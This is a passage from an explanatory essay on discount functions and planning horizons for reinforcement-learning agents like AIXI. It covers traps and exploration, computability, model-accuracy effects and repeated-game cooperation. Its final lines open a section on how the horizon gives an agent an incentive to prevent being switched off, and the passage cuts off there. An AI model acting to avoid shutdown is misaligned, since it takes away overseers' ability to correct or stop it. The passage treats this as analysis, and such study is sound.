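If the horizon grows in proportion to age, as it does with quadratic weights, the agent may keep spending a fixed share of its life on exploration.

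Geometric weights meet the conditions on discounting, but few environments count as recoverable under them. Suppose an agent always needs ten steps without reward to recover from a mistake. With γ = 0.9, those ten steps hold 65% of the remaining weight at any age. With the subgeometric weights e^(−√t)/√t, they hold about 5% when the agent is 10,000 steps old and 0.5% when it is a million steps old. Under the subgeometric weights, the horizon grows fast enough that recovery takes up a shrinking share of the remaining weight, but slowly enough that exploration does not take up a fixed share of the agent's life.

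Subgeometric weights also allow weak asymptotic optimality. Leike and colleagues report that BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added bursts of exploration, achieves this in stochastic environments if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

| | Geometric | Subgeometric | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the effective horizon | None | About √t | In proportion to t |
| Is a Bayesian agent self-optimising in ergodic MDPs? | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes |
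| Can a policy be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments? | Yes | Yes | Not a deterministic one |
| Does Thompson sampling's regret grow more slowly than m? | Yes, but few environments are recoverable | Yes, if the environment is recoverable | Not guaranteed |

By these measures, a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age seems best. Hutter argued for quadratic weights because they need no fixed time scale, an advantage these theorems don't measure.

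### Exploration and traps

In the original two-arm example, the agent can always go back to the old arm. Suppose instead that pulling the new arm breaks the machine if that arm is bad, so both arms give 0 forever. Pulling the new arm then has a value of 0.1 and staying with the old one has a value of 0.9, whatever the discount function. A Bayesian agent therefore never tries the new arm, however long its horizon.

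An asymptotically optimal agent has to try it, because otherwise its value would stay at 0.9 in the environment where it could get 1. If it tries, it has a 90% chance of losing all its future reward, and it then counts as optimal because no action available to it would do better. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps and even forces it to explore them all, in case one contains "hidden treasure".

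Cohen and colleagues turned this objection into a theorem. They assume that the agent cannot get nearly the highest possible reward forever in the true environment. They prove that, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, as they put it, "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act.

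The proof relies on the agent having to repeat every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often, provided the situation in which the plan starts keeps coming up. However often the agent has carried out a plan, it can't rule out a computable environment in which doing so once more leads to the highest reward forever. If each attempt at a dangerous plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 attempts and less than 0.01% after 1,000.

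A similar theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents. They may remain able to bring about their own destruction, but only in situations that become ever rarer. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this way, even in environments that offer the highest reward forever. A different discount function wouldn't protect them, since the theorems hold for any horizon. But the theorems don't specify when an agent would be destroyed, and one that explores as rarely as Lattimore and Hutter's might survive for an extremely long time.

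One response is to give up on asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's tendency to stop exploring is reasonable, given the danger. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He knew he might miss a huge benefit by never trying, but he was right not to jump. However, an agent that accepts such gaps in its knowledge depends heavily on its prior. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, for example, makes an agent avoid things that are safe.

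Another response, common in the literature on MDPs, is to assume that every mistake is recoverable. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world, because it does not account for the mistakes that matter most.

They propose that the agent should leave exploration to a mentor, such as a human. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes the action it expects to be best. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose instead. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. Like the result for Inq, their result requires a bounded effective horizon, so it doesn't cover quadratic weights.

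Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, rewards and traps that gave a reward of −30 on every step after the agent entered one. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor, and it let the mentor choose on only about 7% of steps. The comparison with the other agents is uneven because Mentee had the mentor's help. The result supports using a trustworthy mentor if one is available, but it provides little evidence about how an agent should explore alone.

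Mentee isn't guaranteed to be safe either. Even if the mentor avoids every trap, Mentee can still enter one when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. Cohen and colleagues knew of no stronger guarantee for general environments that didn't also lead to the agent's destruction or incapacity.

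## The cost of planning further ahead

An agent that plans exactly has to consider every possible future up to its planning depth, and the number of these futures grows exponentially with the depth. If there are A actions and E percepts, each step multiplies the number of futures by A × E, so a search to depth h visits about (A × E)ʰ of them.

With two actions and two percepts, there are about a million histories at depth 10 and a trillion at depth 20. A computer that checks a billion histories per second would need a millisecond for depth 10, about 18 minutes for depth 20 and about 37 years for depth 30. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only five steps deeper in the same time.

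Searching the 459 steps that hold 99% of the remaining discount weight for γ = 0.99 would require visiting about 10²⁷⁶ histories. In an MDP, backward induction avoids this because it needs only one value per state at each step. With 1,000 states and two actions, each extra step of planning takes about two million operations, so 459 steps take about a second on the first computer. This saving isn't available in a general environment, where the whole history may matter.

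Sampling makes deep searches practical. UCT, a widely used search method, simulates one possible future at a time and favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations. Simulating 100,000 futures of 20 steps each takes two million steps, whereas the exact search has to cover a trillion histories. But sampling tells the agent little about the distant future. There are already 65,536 histories at depth 8, so 100,000 simulations spread evenly would visit each only once or twice.

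### What an agent could compute with unlimited time

No computer could carry out AIXI's calculation, even with unlimited time. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) measures how uncomputable it is using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they exceed what an ordinary computer can solve. Only the first four levels are needed here.

- Level 1 problems are computable. A program can solve them and stop with the right answer.
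- Level 2 problems are limit computable. A program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, but we may never know that it has settled. One example is whether some other program ever halts. We can run that program and answer "no" until it halts, then switch to "yes".
- Level 3 problems are limit computable for a machine that also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that says whether any ordinary program halts.
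- Level 4 problems need a stronger oracle, which says whether programs that use the halting oracle halt.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at level 2 or below, because ordinary computers can't approximate anything higher. The table shows the levels they found for exactly optimal agents and for ε-optimal agents, whose value is always within ε of the best possible.

| Agent | Finite lifetime, exact | Finite lifetime, ε-optimal | Infinite horizon, exact | Infinite horizon, ε-optimal |
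|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, recursive value | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, iterative value | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

For a single finite lifetime m, the problem is trivial in one sense. Policies can differ in only finitely many ways over the first m steps, so some program has the best policy hard-coded, even if nobody knows which one. Leike and Hutter therefore ask for one method that works for every m.

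Accepting ε-optimality lowers the level by one because the agent no longer has to detect exact ties. Suppose its estimates for two actions are 0.5003 and 0.5001. Further computation may reverse their order, and may keep reversing it forever if the true values are equal. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 can keep its current choice unless another action leads by more than, say, 0.005, so it stops switching once the estimates have nearly converged.

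An infinite horizon doesn't raise the level for an agent that knows its environment, because an ε-optimal agent can ignore rewards beyond its effective horizon. For AIXI, the effect depends on how we define value. The recursive definition counts each reward when the agent receives it. The iterative definition, like the original AIXI formula, excludes all rewards from any future that ends before step m, and then lets m grow.

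Suppose an environment runs a new calculation before each percept and gives a reward of 1 each time one finishes. If a calculation never finishes, the agent receives nothing more. Under the recursive definition, every calculation that finishes adds to the value and nothing later can reduce it, so AIXI can improve its estimate by computing for longer. Under the iterative definition, a single calculation that never finishes makes all the earlier rewards worthless. With a finite lifetime, the agent only has to consider the first m calculations, but with an infinite horizon, it has to know whether all of them finish.

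The recursive definition also better represents what we want the agent to do. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. An agent that uses the iterative value chooses the tiny reward. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), Leike and Hutter rewrote their results using the recursive value, which they consider arguably the correct one.

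The levels in the table are upper bounds. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI isn't computable for any choice of programming language. If it were, a computable environment could simulate AIXI. The environment could give a reward of 0 as long as AIXI did what the simulation predicted, and 1 forever once it did anything else. AIXI would always act as predicted and would come to expect almost no reward from continuing to do so. But this environment would have some fixed weight w in AIXI's mixture, so acting differently would be worth at least w. AIXI would eventually act differently, which contradicts the assumption that the simulation was accurate.

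With an infinite horizon and the iterative value, even ε-optimal AIXI is provably not limit computable for some programming languages. The results for the recursive value are weaker and leave open whether exact AIXI could be at level 2.

An infinite horizon causes a similar problem for agents that seek information instead of reward. These agents have limit-computable ε-optimal policies when the horizon is finite, but Leike and Hutter could generally place the infinite-horizon policies only one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, because looking further ahead can lower an agent's value as well as raise it. BayesExp needs only finite horizons for its bursts of exploration, and Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version that is still weakly asymptotically optimal, provided the effective horizon grows slowly enough compared with the agent's age.

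Being limit computable doesn't make an agent practical. The program eventually settles on a good action, but we can't tell how long that will take.

### Shorter planning with an inaccurate model

Even with unlimited computation, planning further ahead can make an agent's decisions worse if its model of the environment is inaccurate. Suppose a plan works only if 20 steps in a row succeed. Each step has a 90% chance of success, but the agent estimates 95%. It therefore expects the whole plan to work 36% of the time, when the true figure is 12%. If success gives a reward of 5, the agent will prefer this plan to a certain, immediate reward of 1, although the plan's true expected reward is only about 0.6. An agent that ignored distant rewards would choose the immediate reward.

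Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied this effect in MDPs in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent estimates the environment from data and plans with a discount factor γ, but its performance is measured with a higher factor, γₑ. Unlike cutting off the search at a fixed depth, lowering γ doesn't make the agent inconsistent.

"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" compares planning far ahead with a model estimated from limited data to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible model fits chance patterns in a small sample. When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent takes the largest immediate reward, so if the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024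 possible policies can be optimal once γ is close enough to 1. The agent then has more chances to choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in the data.

For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss in total discounted reward is at most

[1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2/(1 − γ)²] × √(ln(2SAN/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. A medium value of γ can therefore give the best guarantee, and the best value rises as n grows.

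The bound explains the direction of the effect but gives almost no information about its size. With ten states, two actions, γₑ = 0.99, n = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above 99 for every γ, although no policy can lose more than 100. At γ = 0.99, the agent would need well over 100,000 samples of every action in every state to bring the bound below 100.

In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and set γₑ to 0.99. For each MDP, they repeatedly generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 ten-step random walks. The best γ for planning averaged roughly between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. At γ = 0.65, the weights add up to about 3 steps' worth of reward, compared with 100 at γ = 0.99.

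These environments probably favour short horizons, because each action leads at random to one of five states out of ten, so its effects fade within a few steps. In the building example, where early work raises every later harvest, such a low γ would greatly reduce the total harvest. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, examines how the loss from a short horizon depends on the rewards and transitions when the model is accurate.

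An agent can choose γ using its own data. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with two of them and tested the resulting policy on a model built from the third. After repeating this for each part, they picked the γ with the best average result. The chosen γ performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data they tested, whereas no single γ worked well for all of them.

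A sampled search can have the same problem even with a perfect simulator, because a small number of simulations gives an inaccurate picture of the future. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT on RockSample, a standard planning problem, with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations. In each case, a medium depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. With too few simulations, searching deeper took longer and lowered the reward.

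The later paper *POMRL* also found that more data reduces the loss and raises the best discount factor for planning. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent learns how inaccurate its model is around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more reliable. It learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) concludes that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't observe the full state.

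### Whether longer tasks need more data

A long horizon may also increase the amount of experience an agent needs. Researchers measure this by the number of episodes it needs to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best. This number depends on how they scale the rewards.

Suppose an agent can receive a reward of up to 1 at each step and must come within 1 of the best possible total. This allows an error of 1% of the maximum in a 100-step episode, but only 0.1% in a 1,000-step episode. The number of episodes needed typically grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error as a fraction of the maximum, so the second target takes about 100 times as many episodes simply because it is stricter. To remove this effect, researchers rescale the rewards so that the total for an episode is at most 1, and an error of 0.01 then always means 1% of the maximum.

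Jiang and Agarwal (2018) noted in *Open Problem* that people perceive long horizons as very challenging, yet the best theoretical results showed only a superficial dependence on the horizon. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether anyone could prove without those assumptions that longer horizons require more data.

According to *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (2020), an earlier conjecture held that the number of episodes needed for learning must grow at least as fast as some power of the horizon H. The paper proves this false for tabular problems, in which the agent can keep a separate record for every state and action. If the total reward is limited to 1, the required number of episodes grows only logarithmically with H. Increasing H from 100 to 1,000 multiplies log H by 1.5. With later algorithms, the number of episodes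 grows similarly slowly even when the agent has to explore before it knows what the rewards will be.

This is possible partly because a longer episode also provides more data. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, an agent can use every step of a 1,000-step episode to estimate them. If they were different at each step, it would have ten times as many probabilities to learn as in a 100-step episode.

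The result is in terms of episodes, so the total number of *steps* still grows slightly faster than H. It does not cover how much computation the agent needs, or whether a neural network can learn equally well when there are too many states to record separately.

### Long tasks and neural networks

Long horizons seem to be a serious practical problem for neural networks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They used four difficult tasks with simulated robots: moving several cubes, solving two different button-pressing puzzles, and walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze. The largest data sets contained a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual number.

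None of the four standard methods in the study solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Their success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Making the network up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

Park and colleagues attribute much of this to the way many algorithms learn values. The learner bases its estimate for each state on its estimate for the next one, so an error in one estimate passes back to the estimates for all the earlier states. If each step in a chain of 4,096 added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the first estimate would be wrong by about 41.

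One remedy is to add up the recorded rewards over n steps before using an estimate. With n = 64, the same chain has only 64 links, and errors of 0.01 would add up to 0.64. The agent's objective still includes every reward up to the end of the task, so this differs from planning with a lower γ.

Park and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. As the lock got longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster than the 64-step learner's. Both learners' estimates were similarly close to the targets they were trained to match, but the one-step learner's were much further from the true values. Its errors also grew with distance from the goal, as we would expect if they were accumulating. Larger networks and slower learning gave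 little or no improvement.

On the robot tasks, n-step rewards substantially improved results in many cases, with the same network size and training objective. Dividing a task into subgoals also helped, though on different tasks. One part of the agent chooses a subgoal and another chooses the actions to reach it, so neither has to learn the whole route from a distant starting point.

Their method, SHARSA, combines the two ideas. It learns from the data which subgoals are plausible, generates several candidates and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It then imitates recorded behaviour to reach that subgoal. SHARSA was the only method to achieve more than trivial success on all four tasks, counting a variant that also uses value estimates to choose individual actions.

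The experiments give good evidence that shortening these chains helps, because the comparison with n-step rewards changes little else. They are less informative about learning in the real world. Park and colleagues gave the agents accurate descriptions of the state instead of camera images, removed goals that might require generalising beyond the data, and left out methods that learn a model of the environment. SHARSA still failed to master all four tasks. The use of n-step rewards also relies on short stretches of the recorded behaviour being close to optimal.

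These results are compatible with the theorem for tabular problems, which shows what a suitable algorithm can achieve when it can record every state separately. Park and colleagues leave open whether deep reinforcement learning could use the same principles to avoid the problem entirely, rather than only reduce the number of links.

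## Repeated games with and without a known end

A known last step often affects what a single long-lived agent does only near the end, but when two agents plan around each other, it can change what both do from the first round.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two players who each maximise their own reward therefore get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

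### A known last round

Suppose the same two players meet for ten rounds, and both know this. Each could now threaten to punish a defection by defecting in later rounds. But no round follows round 10, so both defect in it. In round 9, both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate. The same argument applies to round 8 and to every earlier round. Each player ends up with a total of 10 instead of the 30 they would both get by always cooperating.

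A single agent can use the same backward induction to plan for a known last step, but in a repeated game each player also has to predict the other's choices. The result would be the same if the game lasted a million rounds.

No Nash equilibrium includes any cooperation. If one did, there would be a last round in which someone might cooperate. That player could instead defect in that round and every later one. This would increase the player's reward in that round without reducing it afterwards, because the other player was going to defect in every later round anyway.

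More generally, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if a one-round game has only one Nash equilibrium and is repeated any fixed number of times, the only subgame-perfect outcome is for the players to play that equilibrium in every round.

### A chance of another round

Now suppose that after each round, the game continues with probability δ. As with an uncertain lifetime, this probability acts as a discount factor. Consider a strategy known as *grim trigger*, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever. If both players follow it, each can expect a total of

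3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The situation looks the same in every round, so a player who doesn't gain by defecting now won't gain by defecting later. The threat to defect forever is also credible, because defecting is the best response to a player who will always defect. At δ = 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game lasts only two rounds on average, but it isn't an equilibrium in a game known to last exactly a million rounds.

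The same comparison works for other discount weights, if both players use them. A player who defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation if, in every round, the later rounds together have at least as much weight as the current one. With quadratic weights, the rounds after round t together have t times its weight, so the condition always holds. With a fixed lifetime, the condition fails in the last round, so both players defect there and, by backward induction, in every earlier round.

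Cooperation can unravel even when the players don't know when the game will end. Suppose the game continues with 90% probability after each round but never goes beyond round 100. If the players reach round 100, both will defect. They can therefore reason backwards from round 100 as before, although they will almost certainly never get there.

A moving horizon helps sustain cooperation against an opponent who plays grim trigger. If an agent always counts the next ten rounds, its best plan is to cooperate for nine and defect in the tenth. At each step, the horizon moves one round later, so the agent postpones its defection. It therefore cooperates forever, because of the same inconsistency that made such an agent postpone its reward forever in Hutter's example.

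### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is only one of many equilibria. The folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, covers all average payoffs that the players can achieve together and that give each player more than they could guarantee alone. For each such combination, it states that an equilibrium exists if δ is close enough to 1. (With more than two players, some versions need an extra condition.)

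In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 per round by always defecting. Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds Ann defects while Bob cooperates. Ann averages 4 and Bob averages 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, a patient Bob should accept it, because 1.5 is better than 1. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium because, as Modica (2025) explains in *notes for repeated games*, if your opponents' future play doesn't depend on what you do today, you should choose the best response for today.

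An endless game therefore makes cooperation possible, but the theory no longer predicts what the players will do. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, two of the theory's main contributors, called the theory "somewhat disappointing" for this reason (quoted in Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*).

### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that backward induction can also undermine a threat. Suppose a chain has shops in 20 towns, and a different competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a rival shop. If a competitor enters, the chain can either share the market or start a price war. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a game that can represent one of these encounters, and we can give it the following payoffs.

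| | Competitor | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it will share the market, and the competitor should enter. A price war in town 19 therefore can't affect what happens in town 20, so the chain will share in town 19 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40. If it had fought the first three and scared off the other 17, it would have earned 85.

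The paradox is that the argument seems valid, yet many people would expect the chain to fight and later competitors to stay out. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* notes that the argument fails if there is no last period. Suppose that after each town there is another with probability δ, and that a chain that shares once will face entry in every later town. Fighting costs the chain 2 now but earns it 5 instead of 2 in each later town, so it should fight if 5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.4.

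### Cooperation despite a last round

The sharp contrast between finite and infinite games depends on several assumptions, and cooperation can survive a fixed last round if we relax any of them.

The argument that players will defect in every round of a finite prisoner's dilemma depends on the one-round game having a single equilibrium. Suppose each player can also walk away, which gives both players 0 for that round. Both walking away is then a second equilibrium, because neither player can change the result alone. In a ten-round game, the players can now agree to cooperate for eight rounds and defect in the last two, and to walk away in all the remaining rounds if anyone defects early. A player who defects in round 8 gains 2 but loses 1 in each of the last two rounds, and so gains nothing overall. Each player gets 26 under this agreement, instead of 10 from defecting throughout, and in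 a longer game they would still defect only in the last two rounds. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna proved in 1985 that when each player prefers some one-round equilibria to others, a long finite game can, under mild conditions, have nearly as wide a range of outcomes as an endless one.

Backward induction also assumes that each player is certain the other is rational. Suppose your opponent plays grim trigger with a small probability p and otherwise always defects. In a ten-round game, playing grim trigger earns 30 against the first kind of opponent, while always defecting earns 14. Against the second kind, grim trigger earns 9 and always defecting earns 10. Grim trigger is therefore better if 16p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/17, or about 6%. With 100 rounds, the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

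A rational opponent can exploit this doubt by pretending to be the cooperative kind. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that such uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can explain why rational players cooperate, possibly until almost the last round. The chain store can benefit in the same way if its competitors think it might enjoy price wars. *Reputation and Repeated Games* considers this kind of explanation the most successful.

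Players with limited memory may be unable to exploit the last round. In 1985, Abraham Neyman modelled players as machines with a limited number of internal states. To cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100, a machine has to count the rounds, which takes 100 states, while grim trigger needs only two. With our payoffs, defecting against grim trigger before round 100 brings no gain, so if both machines have between 2 and 99 states, cooperating in all 100 rounds is an equilibrium.

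Finally, the number of rounds must be *common knowledge*, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Neyman later showed in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a very small departure from this condition is enough to allow cooperation. It also lets players come close to any other outcome they could achieve together that gives each at least what they could guarantee alone.

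### How the players perceive the end

No human relationship lasts 200 years. If backward induction were a good guide to behaviour, this limit alone should stop people from cooperating.

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that a good model should describe a situation as the people in it perceive it. In *A Course in Game Theory* (1994), Osborne and Rubinstein applied this idea to repeated games, recommending an infinite model if the players always expect another round and a finite model if they clearly perceive a last one. Two neighbouring shopkeepers will both retire eventually, but if neither thinks about that when setting prices, we should use an infinite model of their rivalry. We should use a finite model for a tenant who knows she is moving out next month, even though her tenancy may have lasted longer than many business rivalries.

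Rubinstein held that players generally perceive even a short game with a known number of rounds as endless. It's hard to see why someone who is otherwise rational would think of 20 rounds as infinitely many. An infinite model also doesn't explain why players often start defecting as the last round approaches. This second objection is weaker if we accept Rubinstein's view that game theory studies the concepts people use in social reasoning and doesn't try to predict behaviour.

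The theory would also be circular if we called a game "perceived as infinite" whenever people cooperate, because no result could then contradict it. We need independent evidence of what the players perceive, or a rule for when they start to take the end into account. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, try to make the idea of a game perceived as infinite precise with a version of set theory that treats huge quantities as equivalent if people can't tell them apart. Their solution to the chain-store paradox then depends on the criterion for telling quantities apart.

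### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

People might cooperate more in games with a higher δ only because those games last longer. To test this, Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length that ended after a fixed number of rounds. In the experiment, 390 students played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half of the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game would continue. The probability of continuing was 0, ½ or ¾, which gives an expected length of 1, 2 or 4 rounds. In the other half, the students knew that each game would last exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds. Nobody played more than one game with the same partner.

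The table shows how often students cooperated once they had played three games of the same kind.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round (probability 0) | 9% | – | – | – |
| One round (fixed) | 10% | – | – | – |
| Random ending, probability ½ | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | – | – |
| Random ending, probability ¾ | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
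| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In the first round of the longer games, students whose game had a random ending cooperated more than those who knew it would last four rounds, although both groups could expect four rounds in total. The gap grew from 11 percentage points in round 1 to 24 in round 4. Students in the last round of the fixed four-round game cooperated about as rarely as those who played only one round.

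Dal Bó also tested the threshold for δ with two sets of payoffs. In the first, a player earned 100 for defecting alone, 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, so the threshold is (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54. In the second, players earned 75 for mutual cooperation and 45 for mutual defection, which lowers the threshold to about 0.45. With a continuation probability of ½, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only with the second set. At that probability, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with the second set, compared with 3% with the first.

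These results support the theory's predictions about when cooperation becomes more common. But even with a continuation probability of ¾, which is high enough to sustain cooperation, students chose to cooperate only 38% of the time. The folk theorem allows this, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

The random games could not have gone on forever, and the students knew that the experimenter would eventually end the session. Strict backward induction from that limit predicts no cooperation. The students' behaviour fits Osborne and Rubinstein's advice better, because a distant limit seemed to matter much less to them than a last round they could anticipate.

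### Unravelling with experience

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to defect sooner in games with a known end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed data from five of them, with 340 subjects in total, in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). As subjects gained experience, average cooperation rose in games of ten rounds and fell in games of two or four.

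They then ran their own experiment, in which students played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. Every game had four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, a lone defector got 63 and the other player 22; in the "difficult" version, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

For each combination, we can calculate how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger before it is worth playing it yourself, assuming each of you either plays grim trigger or always defects. The same calculation gave 6% for ten rounds with our payoffs.

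| Game | Probability needed | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle rows would need the same probability. If people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds, they should cooperate more in the eight-round game, but the rates of first-round cooperation did not differ significantly. This suggests that a longer game encourages cooperation mainly by increasing the possible gain from it without changing the risk of cooperating with a defector in the first round.

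In the easy eight-round game, experience had two opposite effects. At first, many students switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. Over time, most learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect for the rest of the game, which increased cooperation in the early rounds. But if your partner plans to start defecting in round 7, you do best to start in round 6. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier every ten games.

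Cooperation therefore broke down from the last round backwards, as backward induction predicts, but the students learned this gradually from experience. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and used it to simulate many more games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after 1,000 simulated games, though slowly falling. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%. The simulation can't show whether cooperation would eventually disappear, and it assumes that people would keep learning in the same way far beyond the 30 games they played.

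Almost no players with some experience cooperated in the last round, which is evidence against treating every game of known length as endless. The results also show that people can know exactly when a game will end and still cooperate for most of it.

### The horizon AIXI needs in games

An agent that plays chess games of equal length one after another needs a horizon only as long as a single game, as in any series of independent episodes. Hutter shows that an agent with this horizon will play perfectly if it knows the rules and its opponent plays perfectly.

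AIXI would have to learn the rules from its rewards. If it receives a reward only at the end of each game, it cannot use what that reward tells it until the next game, so it needs a series of games. Hutter expects it to learn first which moves are illegal, then how to delay a loss, and finally how to win.

Delaying a loss can become a problem if the length of a game varies. If an agent counts only the next 40 moves, a loss on move 41 doesn't affect its choices, so it may drag out a lost game instead of starting a new one that it could win. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter therefore calls for a horizon much longer than the average game. But, as he notes, his proof that AIXI's predictions become accurate covers only horizons that are short compared with AIXI's experience so far. He suspects that errors about the more distant future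 would have little effect on its actions, but he doesn't prove this.

The prisoner's dilemma is different because the opponent may respond in later rounds to what the agent does now. Suppose an agent with a lifetime of 100 steps knows that its opponent plays grim trigger. It should cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, for a total reward of 302. Cooperation doesn't unravel any further, because the opponent follows a fixed rule and doesn't reason backwards from the end. It unravels completely only if both players anticipate the last round. AIXI's theory doesn't establish whether two AIXI agents would do so, because each considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI isn't computable.

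## How the horizon affects incentives to survive and keep options open

When people switch an agent off, it loses all its later rewards, so how much it should do to prevent this depends on how much those rewards count. The same applies to any other irreversible step that reduces what the agent can do later.

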